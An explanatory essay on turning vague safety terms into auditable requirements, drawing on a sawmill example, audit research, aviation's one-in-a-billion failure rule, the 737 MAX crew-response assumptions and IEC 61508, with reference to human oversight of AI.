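# How vague safety terms become auditable requirements, and what this means for human oversight of AI

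## What makes a safety requirement auditable

A safety requirement states what a product, an organisation or a person must do to keep people from harm. Some requirements are easy to check. If a ladder must carry 150 kilograms, an inspector can load it with that weight. Other requirements state an aim without saying how to test for it: aircraft designers must make catastrophic failures "extremely improbable", nuclear engineers must provide "defense in depth", and companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union must design them for effective human oversight. Few people object to these aims, but two inspectors can look at the same design and disagree about whether it passes.

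A requirement is auditable if its wording leads two competent assessors with the same evidence to the same verdict. To make a vague term auditable, somebody has to decide what to measure, how much is enough and what counts as proof. Engineers and regulators have done this for several terms, sometimes well, and left others undefined for decades. Their experience matters for AI because legislators wrote human oversight into law before anyone had settled how to test it.

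### Who writes the rules and who checks them

Legislators pass laws, and regulators, such as an aviation authority or a nuclear inspectorate, write more detailed rules under those laws and enforce them. Companies have to obey both. By contrast, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body adopts for repeated or continuous use and that is not compulsory to follow. The international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union. Their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC, which often work together as CEN-CENELEC, and ETSI.

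Committees write the standards. National standards bodies nominate experts, usually from the industry concerned, and a small working group prepares a draft that then goes through rounds of comment and voting. ISO plans on 18, 24 or 36 months for this process. Its committees aim for consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This gives a committee a reason to choose wording that all the main parties can accept, whether that is a number or another adjective.

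Voluntary standards gain legal weight when a public authority accepts them as a way to meet legal requirements. A regulator may publish an acceptable means of compliance, which is one way to show that a rule is met. A company can propose another method, but then has to persuade the regulator that it works. The EU usually relies on harmonised standards, which are European standards that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission finds that a standard covers the legal requirements, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and a product that follows the standard is then presumed to conform to those requirements. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the product does not comply.

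This arrangement works best when the law is precise. In a recital to the 2012 regulation, the European Union (2012) said legislators should define essential requirements precisely so that the standards bodies do not misinterpret them. Where a law contains only "appropriate" or "effective", the committee has to choose the threshold, and the presumption of conformity gives that choice legal force. The Commission reviews the committee's choice, but has little to check it against when the law's only criterion is a word like "effective".

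Someone then has to compare the product with the text. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards or regulations. Manufacturers may assess their own products, buyers may assess their suppliers, or an independent body may assess the product and issue a certificate, which ISO itself does not do. Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders place little trust in companies' internal audits, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

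Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that something meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification serves the real need. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* links verification to every "shall" in the requirements, and validation to use by typical users in realistic or simulated conditions. The two tests can look identical to an observer, but an auditor who has only the specification can perform verification and not validation.

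### Five parts of an auditable requirement

NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, lists unverifiable terms, including "safe", "adequate", "appropriate", "sufficient", "robust" and "quickly". Much safety legislation relies on such terms. Before anyone can audit a vague term, it needs a definition, a quantity or observable condition, a threshold, a method of demonstration, and a record.

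A hypothetical sawmill has a rule that "the operator can stop the machine in time". Logs travel along a conveyor to a saw, and occasionally one contains an old nail, which can shatter the blade and injure people nearby. The operator watches the logs and has a stop button.

The definition comes first because "in time" could mean before the nail touches the blade, before the blade breaks, or before a fragment hits someone. Suppose the mill chooses the first meaning. It must also define "the operator", which should mean anyone on the roster, not just the foreman with twenty years' practice.

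A suitable quantity is the number of seconds from when the nail comes into view to when the conveyor stops. This includes the time to notice the nail, decide what to do, press the button and wait for the brakes. Some requirements don't need a number. For example, anyone can observe whether the operator can reach the button from the chair.

To set the threshold, the mill works out how long the operator has. The nail comes into view six metres from the blade and the conveyor moves at half a metre per second, so the time available before harm is 12 seconds. The mill limits the time required for the whole stop to 9 seconds, which leaves a time margin of 3 seconds. Because people vary, it also has to specify how often they must succeed, and it chooses 95 per cent of occasions. Together these figures form the acceptance criterion, the threshold or condition that evidence must meet for the requirement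 to count as satisfied. The choice of 95 per cent is a judgement that depends on how bad a shattered blade is and what a slower line would cost. NASA advises asking what the worst result would be if the tolerance were two or three times as wide. Any threshold also imposes a sharp cutoff on a danger that changes gradually. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the example of a shutdown valve with a maximum closing time of 15 seconds, which counts as working if it closes in 14 seconds and as failed if it takes 16.

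The method of demonstration might be unannounced trials in which a supervisor sends down a log with a marked nail. The threshold determines how many trials are needed. If operators succeeded only 95 per cent of the time, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 59. So 59 straight successes support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is at least 95 per cent. A 99 per cent target would require 299 straight successes, and a 99.9 per cent target nearly 3,000. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble ordinary work.

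Finally, an auditable requirement needs a record of the date, hour, operator, conveyor speed and stopping time for every trial, including failures. Without it, a second assessor cannot repeat the first one's reasoning and has to take it on trust.

Two assessors would now apply the sawmill's rule in the same way, but the rule can still fail to protect the blade. If the mill later speeds up the conveyor to 0.8 metres per second, the nail reaches the blade in 7.5 seconds. An operator who stops the line in 8 seconds meets the 9-second limit but loses the blade. Verification succeeds because the operator met the limit, but validation fails because the limit no longer protects the blade. A more careful drafter would have required the line to stop by a set margin before the nail reaches the blade.

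The rule also combines product and personnel requirements, which engineers prefer to keep separate. NASA's checklist, for example, treats sentences that begin "The operator shall" as descriptions of operations, which belong in another document. But the 9 seconds depend on both the brakes and the operator. The manufacturer can answer for the brakes and the mill for the training, but neither can answer for the result alone. Oversight of an AI system is similarly split between the company that builds the system and the organisation that uses it.

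### Outcomes, processes and two kinds of failure

The 9-second limit is an outcome requirement, which specifies what a system or person must achieve. A process requirement specifies how people must design, document or manage something. For example, the mill might have to train every operator for two days, or have a second engineer review the wiring of the stop button. NASA's checklist favours outcome requirements, on the principle that a requirement should state what designers need to achieve and let them decide how. Safety standards still contain many process requirements, mainly because engineers can estimate the rate of some failures but not others.

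IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for electronic safety systems, divides failures into random and systematic ones. A random failure comes from hardware wearing out or breaking. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, describes it as "your kit breaks." No one can predict when a given part will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of parts is predictable. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or software. According to *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove the cause. A new part of the same design will fail again. Lundteigen and Rausand's examples include a valve installed backwards and a gas detector left covered after commissioning.

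The notes to IEC 61508 state that engineers can quantify the rates of random failures with reasonable accuracy, but not those of systematic failures. A systematic fault has no effect until its triggering condition occurs, so ten thousand hours of testing without that condition reveal nothing about it. Once engineers find and repair the fault, the old failure count no longer describes the system. Lundteigen and Rausand acknowledge the counter-argument that if the triggering conditions occur at random, the failures do too, and statistics apply. That seems right, but the resulting rate holds only while the conditions of use stay the same.

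A committee that cannot set a testable failure rate for design mistakes can still prescribe how to specify, review and test a design. The process requirement then replaces a requirement on the outcome, but following the process does not guarantee that outcome. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, manufacturers' failure rates cover mainly random hardware failures, on the argument that good procedures have taken care of the rest. Users often see higher rates in operation.

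Human errors can also be random or systematic. Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce a scheme from an ISO technical report that classifies slips in routine tasks as random failures, and errors caused by poor training, a bad interface or a faulty procedure as systematic failures. A mill can estimate an error rate for an operator who looks away at the wrong moment once in a thousand logs. But if the display hides a warning whenever two alarms sound together, every operator will miss it, and an error rate measured when alarms don't coincide will not predict that.

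### What auditing does to the organisations under audit

An auditor of a process mostly reads documents, because they are the traces it leaves. The accounting scholar Michael Power saw a general danger in this in *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997). He argued that political demands for accountability had greatly expanded auditing, that organisations had formalised their work to make it auditable, and that audits often harmed organisations by imposing values of their own. In a 1994 paper, he had described one way this happens: auditors stop inspecting the work and start inspecting the organisation's system for monitoring itself. In the sawmill, an auditor would read immaculate training logs, but nobody would ever send a nail down the line.

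*There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) defends auditing against Power's 1994 paper. Maltby argues that Power never defines audit, and so can blame it for almost anything. Power also leaves out the people who would gain from better audits, such as employees and creditors who could have cut their losses had an auditor warned them. Audits of public money go back at least to the twelfth-century English Exchequer, which fits badly with the claim that modern financial audit colonised the public sector. Maltby also finds the evidence thin, citing a study of public management in eight countries that found no dramatic growth in the role of audit. The paper ends by calling the complaints of professionals a "stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". Maltby's strongest objection is the one about evidence. The remark about motives may be fair, but it does not show that audits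 work. Power's position has since shifted somewhat. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) accepts that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may enhance them.

Better evidence came from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. The requirement had all five parts, including a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard report form. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had an independent agency repeat the measurements at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. In the ordinary system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost, so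 some had presumably not taken them.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had a fifth of the readings checked; in the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show which had the largest effect. It does suggest that Power and Maltby were each partly right, since the audits had been a paper ritual and changing who chose and paid the auditor largely ended it. Precise wording lets two honest assessors agree, but it does not stop an assessor from filing a false report.

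### Human oversight and automation bias

Human oversight is the monitoring of an automated system by an assigned person, the overseer, who can disregard, correct or stop it. A recruiter who can overrule a program's ranking of job applicants is an overseer, and so is an engineer who can halt software that is acting on its own. An auditor can easily check whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has the authority to press it. Checking whether the overseer would notice that something is wrong is much harder. The most familiar obstacle to noticing is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

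Suppose the sawmill buys a metal detector with a warning lamp. The lamp is nearly always right, and after some months the operator watches it more than the wood. When the detector misses a nail, the operator now misses it too, though they would have spotted it a year earlier. The operator also stops the line for a clean log when the lamp lights up for no reason.

If the detector misses one nail in 100 and an unaided operator misses one in 20, the two together should miss one in 2,000 only if the operator is as likely to catch the nails that the detector misses as any others. Automation bias makes that less likely. Repeating the 59 trials with the detector switched on would mostly test the detector. To test the operator, the mill would have to send down nails that the detector is set to miss.

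## Aviation: defining "extremely improbable" and the pilot's response time

Under US regulations, companies that build large passenger aircraft must design the systems so that any catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable" and does not result from a single failure. The rule, section 25.1309, gives no number. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a design before it carries passengers, puts the number at about one chance in a billion per flight hour, on average, in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024). The circular describes an acceptable way to comply with the rule.

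The number works fairly well for parts that wear out or break, but less well for software. The FAA does not try to set a number for pilots, although many safety assessments depend on what pilots do in the first seconds after a failure.

### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

The figure goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators had to certify Concorde. According to the FAA, the regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. They reasoned that the chance of a severe accident from all of Concorde's systems together should stay below one in ten million per flight hour.

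To check a design against that total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the probabilities, which the regulators came to see as impractical. When they carried the Concorde rules over into Britain's general airworthiness requirements, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each one an equal share:

- 10⁻⁶ severe accidents per flight hour × 1/10 due to systems = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour
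- 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all pitch control. Different broken parts may lead to the same failure condition. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and still uses the same values.

All three inputs are round numbers, and the figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was chosen for convenience. A design with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would meet the requirement for every one, but its total risk would be three times what the British regulators intended.

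How often catastrophic events occur also depends on the size of the fleet. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye that explains what the British had in mind. If there were a hundred catastrophic conditions, each at the probability limit, and 100 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, one of those conditions would occur every 30-odd years, which Lloyd and Tye considered close to "virtually never". But as Ladkin points out, fleets are now much larger, and Boeing has delivered more than 11,000 737s. On Lloyd and Tye's assumptions, a fleet of 10,000 would have three such events a year.

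This creates a mismatch with the FAA's verbal definition, under which an extremely improbable failure condition is one not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. Over 30 years, 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 900 million hours. A condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 60 per cent chance of occurring at least once in that time. For a fleet of 100 aircraft, the chance would be below 1 per cent. The numerical limit was consistent with the verbal definition when regulators wrote them, but for the largest fleets it no longer is, unless the design keeps the probability well below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

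### Matching probability to severity

The one-in-a-billion limit applies only to the worst outcomes. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and allows the milder ones to happen more often.

| Class | Typical effects | Allowed likelihood | Meaning in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | – | – |
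| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | Likely at least once in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | Unlikely in the life of any one aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of them | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to be reliable, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | May happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ or less |
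| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Should never happen in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The FAA qualifies each figure with "on the order of". For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, it accepts a factor of three, so a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still count as extremely improbable. For major conditions the factor is two. The FAA may accept a larger factor case by case, because data on component failure rates are seldom precise enough for an accurate estimate.

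The average is the number of times engineers predict a condition will occur over the life of the whole fleet, divided by the fleet's total flight hours. It can understate a risk that arises only at certain moments, such as during landing. A manufacturer could make such a failure look ten times rarer by averaging its probability over a ten-hour flight. The FAA prevents this by having engineers divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the length of the flight.

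To produce the estimate, engineers often draw a fault tree. They start from the catastrophic outcome, work down to the combinations of part failures that could cause it, and combine the parts' failure rates. If two independent parts must both fail, the engineers multiply their probabilities of failure. A manufacturer can therefore support a claim of one in a billion with parts that are each far less reliable.

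The multiplication becomes less favourable if one of the failures can stay hidden. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with an undetected contaminated valve in the system that reverses an engine's thrust after landing. A short circuit then caused the reverser to deploy in flight, and 223 people died. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the current rule, used this crash to argue that the old regulations did too little about hidden failures. Manufacturers now have to eliminate them as far as practical and limit the rest. For example, if the chance that a hidden failure is already present is 1 in 1,000, the probability of the second failure must be no more than about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour to keep the product at 10⁻⁹.

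### The ban on catastrophic single failures

The second half of the rule requires engineers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to show that the aircraft would survive. A part with a demonstrated failure rate of one in a trillion would still violate the rule if its failure alone could bring down the aircraft. British regulators had the same policy for Concorde, which is why their original standard gave no number for catastrophic conditions.

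The ban is easier to audit than the number, because two assessors can trace the same wiring diagram and check what happens if a given part fails. But they need to agree on what counts as one failure. The FAA's definition includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. Losing two computers that share a power supply may therefore count as a single failure, and so may losing two sensors that the same mechanic could install wrongly.

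There are a few exceptions, such as jammed flight controls and debris from a disintegrating engine, which other rules cover. The FAA also accepts that some failures are so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would "unequivocally conclude" they would not occur. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to make that argument, so they cannot cite the one-in-a-billion figure to excuse a single point of failure.

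### Why meeting the number does not show compliance

A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ gives the FAA "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies. The calculation depends on failure rates, on assumptions about independence and on the engineers having thought of every relevant way the design could fail. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, the FAA will not accept a calculation to the contrary. The FAA also applies the numbers only to "statistically controllable" hazards and says that they are not targets for the accident rate.

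For a very simple, conventional system, an applicant may be able to rely on engineering judgement and the service record of similar equipment to show, without any calculation, that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

"Extremely improbable" is only partly auditable, if auditable means that two assessors would reach the same verdict. Assessors can check the arithmetic and compliance with the ban on single failures, but competent assessors may disagree about whether the list of failures is complete and whether the assumptions are reasonable. The FAA could have removed that disagreement by accepting the calculated probability as sufficient, but manufacturers could then have passed with a correct calculation that left out the failures that mattered.

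### Why testing cannot confirm the number

An obvious way to check a failure rate is to run the system and wait. Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs enough failure-free hours that a system with exactly that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of lasting so long:

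e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

This is the continuous version of the sawmill calculation, in which 59 successful stops supported a 95 per cent success rate. For λ = 10⁻⁹, *T* is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years, and a single failure would lengthen the test.

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers cannot easily get around this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA began with a slightly different target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

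They then considered whether engineers could test for a shorter time and extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as its bugs are removed. They took data from six experimental programs and assumed that the trend would continue. One program would reach the target after engineers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

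Hardware engineers solve a similar problem with redundancy, but this works less well for software because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. If three separately written versions of a program vote on each output, and each version fails once in a million runs, the chance that two or more fail together is about three in a trillion, provided that the failures are independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. A test that finds no joint failures is also weak evidence of independence. If each of the three versions failed once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occurred once in 10 million, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate their rate by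 a factor of several hundred.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after a run without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after *t* hours without failure there is an even chance that the system will last another *t* hours, so a billion failure-free hours would justify only an even bet on the next billion. An observer who started out confident in the system could reach a stronger belief sooner, but would need evidence for that initial confidence. A good record for the development method provides little such evidence. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, their formula gives about one chance in twelve that it fails the next time.

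Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. The doubt is then whether the simulation resembles real flight and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also complain that people credit them with a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, when they had claimed that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is a fair warning against giving up on measurement, but it does not make it possible to demonstrate a rate of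 one failure in a billion hours by testing before certification.

### Rules for writing software in place of a failure rate

The aviation industry responded with a process requirement. Since the 1980s, manufacturers have followed successive versions of DO-178, a standard for developing airborne software from the industry body RTCA. Its drafters considered setting numerical limits on software errors but decided against it because they knew of no sufficiently reliable way to estimate them. The current version, DO-178C, instead requires more work from developers when the software could cause more harm.

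The five levels range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At level A, developers must meet 71 objectives, such as tracing every requirement to the code that implements it and having someone other than the author check certain results. At level D, where a failure would have minor effects, they must meet 26. Level C requires tests that execute every statement in the program, and level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. IEC 61508 takes a similar approach in industry with its safety integrity levels.

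The FAA calls this development assurance and accepts it for systems too complex to test exhaustively. An auditor can check every objective against a document or a test result, so two auditors should mostly agree. But they would be agreeing about how the developers worked, and nobody has established that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini criticized regulators for requiring a very low failure probability that they cannot verify, and so certifying the software by some other, insufficient method.

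Defenders of the standard have since used the same mathematics against Littlewood and Strigini, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, the drafters were right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They add that good practice gives evidence about whether a program is free of faults, which is different from evidence about how often a faulty program fails. They also found little hard evidence on how much the recommended practices help. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't settle what a regulator should do with an aircraft that is ready for certification now. The drafters had a more practical answer to that question.

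### Downer's criticism and the service record

In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, extends the objection from software to the whole aircraft. He argues that no combination of tests and models can justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours, because every test is an imperfect copy of reality. For example, to check whether an engine can survive a collision with birds, engineers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, avoiding thawed ones because they have lost moisture. Experts still dispute which birds to use, how many, and at what speed. Such doubts hardly matter for a claim of one failure in a thousand hours, but to justify one in a billion, engineers would have to be right about circumstances so rare that nobody has seen them.

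*Rational Accidents*, Downer's 2024 book on technologies that society cannot allow to fail, has the same theme. Downer argues that some accidents happen because engineers held a reasonable belief that turned out to be false, and that no amount of diligence would have revealed the error in advance.

The reply is that airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Manufacturers sell thousands of nearly identical aircraft that fly almost continuously, so the service record is long enough to check the predictions. The FAA defends its unchanged numbers by pointing out that the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. Downer accepts the record, which is why the article speaks of a paradox, but credits it to how manufacturers worked rather than to the calculations. They investigated their failures and near misses for decades, and they changed their designs slowly enough for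 the lessons to carry over. Nuclear engineers make similar calculations, but reactors are too few and too varied for anyone to check those calculations in the same way.

A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flies about 30 million hours a year. Under the zero-failure formula, one year without a systems-related catastrophe would support the overall limit of one in ten million, but confirming the limit for a single failure condition would take a century. The service record therefore supports the regime as a whole, including the slow design changes and the accident investigations, much better than it supports any one calculation. A new function on a new model has no service record yet.

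Downer adds in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that outsiders can never fully audit the habits behind the record. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications of old ones, but they cannot perfectly define a light modification. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, was a modification of an aircraft that first flew in 1967.

### The 737 MAX and the pilots Boeing assumed

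A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft had entered service, none for as long as two years. The fleet had therefore flown a few million hours at most, whereas the British calculation had allowed one severe accident from all systems in ten million hours.

Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It was meant to act when the nose rose too steeply relative to the oncoming air. On each accident flight a sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

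MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, and Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes lower. At that level a single failure is permissible, and the limit is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour instead of 10⁻⁹. The rating depended on how the pilots responded. Boeing reasoned that they would notice the nose dropping, pull back on the controls and correct the stabiliser. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise runaway trim, a familiar fault in which it moves by itself, and switch off its motor. A crew that did all this promptly would have extra work and some loss of safety margin, which is what "major" means, but if the crew did not, the same sensor fault could destroy the aircraft.

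An assumption about people had thus determined which row of the severity table applied, and therefore what the numerical limit was and whether the ban applied. Engineers could then carry out every later step correctly and still certify a dangerous design.

Federal guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. Boeing did not revise this assumption even though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee.

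Boeing's engineers checked the hazard rating in a simulator. They moved the stabiliser as a faulty MCAS would and observed how pilots coped, but they did not simulate the false sensor reading that would set MCAS off. In a real aircraft, that reading also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and brings up warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test pilots therefore faced one clear symptom. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes the Ethiopian crew facing alarms that "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit". Safety depended on how pilots would respond to a failed sensor, which the test did not measure.

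The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined the certification in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The NTSB was concerned that the accident pilots' responses did not match the assumptions behind the hazard assessments. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, pointed out that both crews had faced several alarms and alerts at once. The NTSB took no position in the report on whether the pilots had acted correctly. This was sensible, because a safety assessment should hold for the pilots who will actually fly the aircraft.

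The NTSB also found that the FAA's guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). The NTSB made seven recommendations, which included asking the FAA to have manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure could produce and to develop better methods for validating manufacturers' assumptions about pilots.

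In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in its certification documents. It also found that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how MCAS worked. Boeing had changed the design to extend MCAS to low speeds and raise the largest movement in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The panel found that engineers had not adequately reviewed, updated or validated their assumptions as the design changed. The sawmill made the same mistake when it sped up the conveyor and kept the 9-second limit.

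### Credit for crew action since 2020

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. According to the FAA, section 115 instructs it to emphasise that manufacturers must clearly document certain technical details and failure modes, and how long pilots take to respond to them. The 2024 circular implements that instruction. Congress thereby strengthened the record, one of the five parts of an auditable requirement, and an assessor should now be able to find the assumed response time and challenge it.

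Manufacturers may still take credit for crew action, meaning that they can count on the pilots when they rate a failure or calculate its probability. To do so, they should verify three things:

- The aircraft actually gives the warning, in all the relevant flight phases and conditions.
- The crew will recognise it.
- There is a reasonable expectation that the crew will complete the necessary action successfully and in time.

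The action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or get in the way of other safety tasks. Engineers should consult pilots and human factors specialists on these points, and in complex situations they may have to confirm the answers in a simulator or in flight. They should also work out what happens if the crew responds late or does nothing, and consider whether the number of simultaneous failures would affect the crew's performance. Crew action is no substitute for proper system design, so if the crew may not respond in time, the manufacturer has to determine which tasks or systems to change.

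These instructions address much of what went wrong with MCAS, but they don't set a maximum response time, a minimum success rate or a required number of test pilots. The FAA says it does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, engineers can assume that the pilot will take the corrective action satisfactorily. They give the pilot's response either full credit or none, rather than a failure rate like the one they use for a valve in the same analysis.

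This simplification can hide a risk far above the limit. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours and the aircraft will crash unless the pilots respond correctly. To keep the chance of a crash at one in a billion per hour, the pilots could fail to respond correctly only once in 10,000 sensor failures. Failing once in 100 might look like an excellent result in a simulator, but it would make crashes a hundred times more frequent than the limit allows. Demonstrating a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 consecutive correct responses from pilots who did not know that the failure was coming.

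The FAA therefore has good reason to doubt that anyone could verify such a figure. But a manufacturer could demonstrate a more modest one, such as the time within which 95 per cent of ordinary crews respond when all the alarms are sounding. Nuclear plants already time their operators for comparable purposes. Under the circular, the manufacturer and the FAA decide for each design how much evidence makes an expectation about the crew "reasonable".

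## IEC 61508: turning "safety integrity" into levels

Chemical plants and factories rely on automatic safety functions. For example, if the pressure in a vessel rises too far, a sensor detects it and a controller shuts its feed valve. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, calls the dependability of such a function its "safety integrity" and divides it into four levels. Engineers can estimate whether the hardware reaches its level. They usually can't do this for software, so the standard grades how developers work, much as DO-178C does in aviation. Process engineers also estimate how often an operator will fail to respond to an alarm, although the FAA considers this kind of estimate infeasible for pilots.

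### From national guidance to an international standard

In the 1980s companies began to replace hardwired safety circuits with computers, which offered more functions and could check themselves for faults. But according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), many of these companies specified safety requirements inadequately, had poor procedures for validating software, and kept documents that did not match what was in the plant.

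*Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) describes one accident from this period. The designers of a computer-controlled chemical reactor specified that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. The computer also had to increase the flow of cooling water just after a catalyst entered the reactor. One day a fault occurred right after the catalyst went in, so the computer kept the water at its old flow, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Engineers had done a hazard analysis beforehand, but the programmers were unsure what it meant to leave the variables as they were.

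In 1981, the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry. *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems* (Bell, 1986) reported that HSE consulted widely on fuller guidance in 1984. HSE published guidelines in 1987. According to Brazendale (1995), the responses showed a demand for a generic standard.

German engineers had meanwhile developed a way to grade risks without calculating them. Their 1989 preliminary standard contained a risk graph, a decision diagram that led from a few qualitative judgements, such as how badly people could be hurt, to one of eight requirement classes. According to Industrial Automation India's *Life before IEC/EN 61508* (2023), these classes later gave rise to the four levels of IEC 61508. Classes 5 and 6, for example, correspond to level 3.

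The international committee had to reconcile countries with different laws on risk and industries with different habits. Wilson and Black, who worked for the HSE and BP, write that it resolved most of its difficulties by "careful selection of words" that let companies meet the essential requirements in several ways. They warn that some of these options may not satisfy the law in every country.

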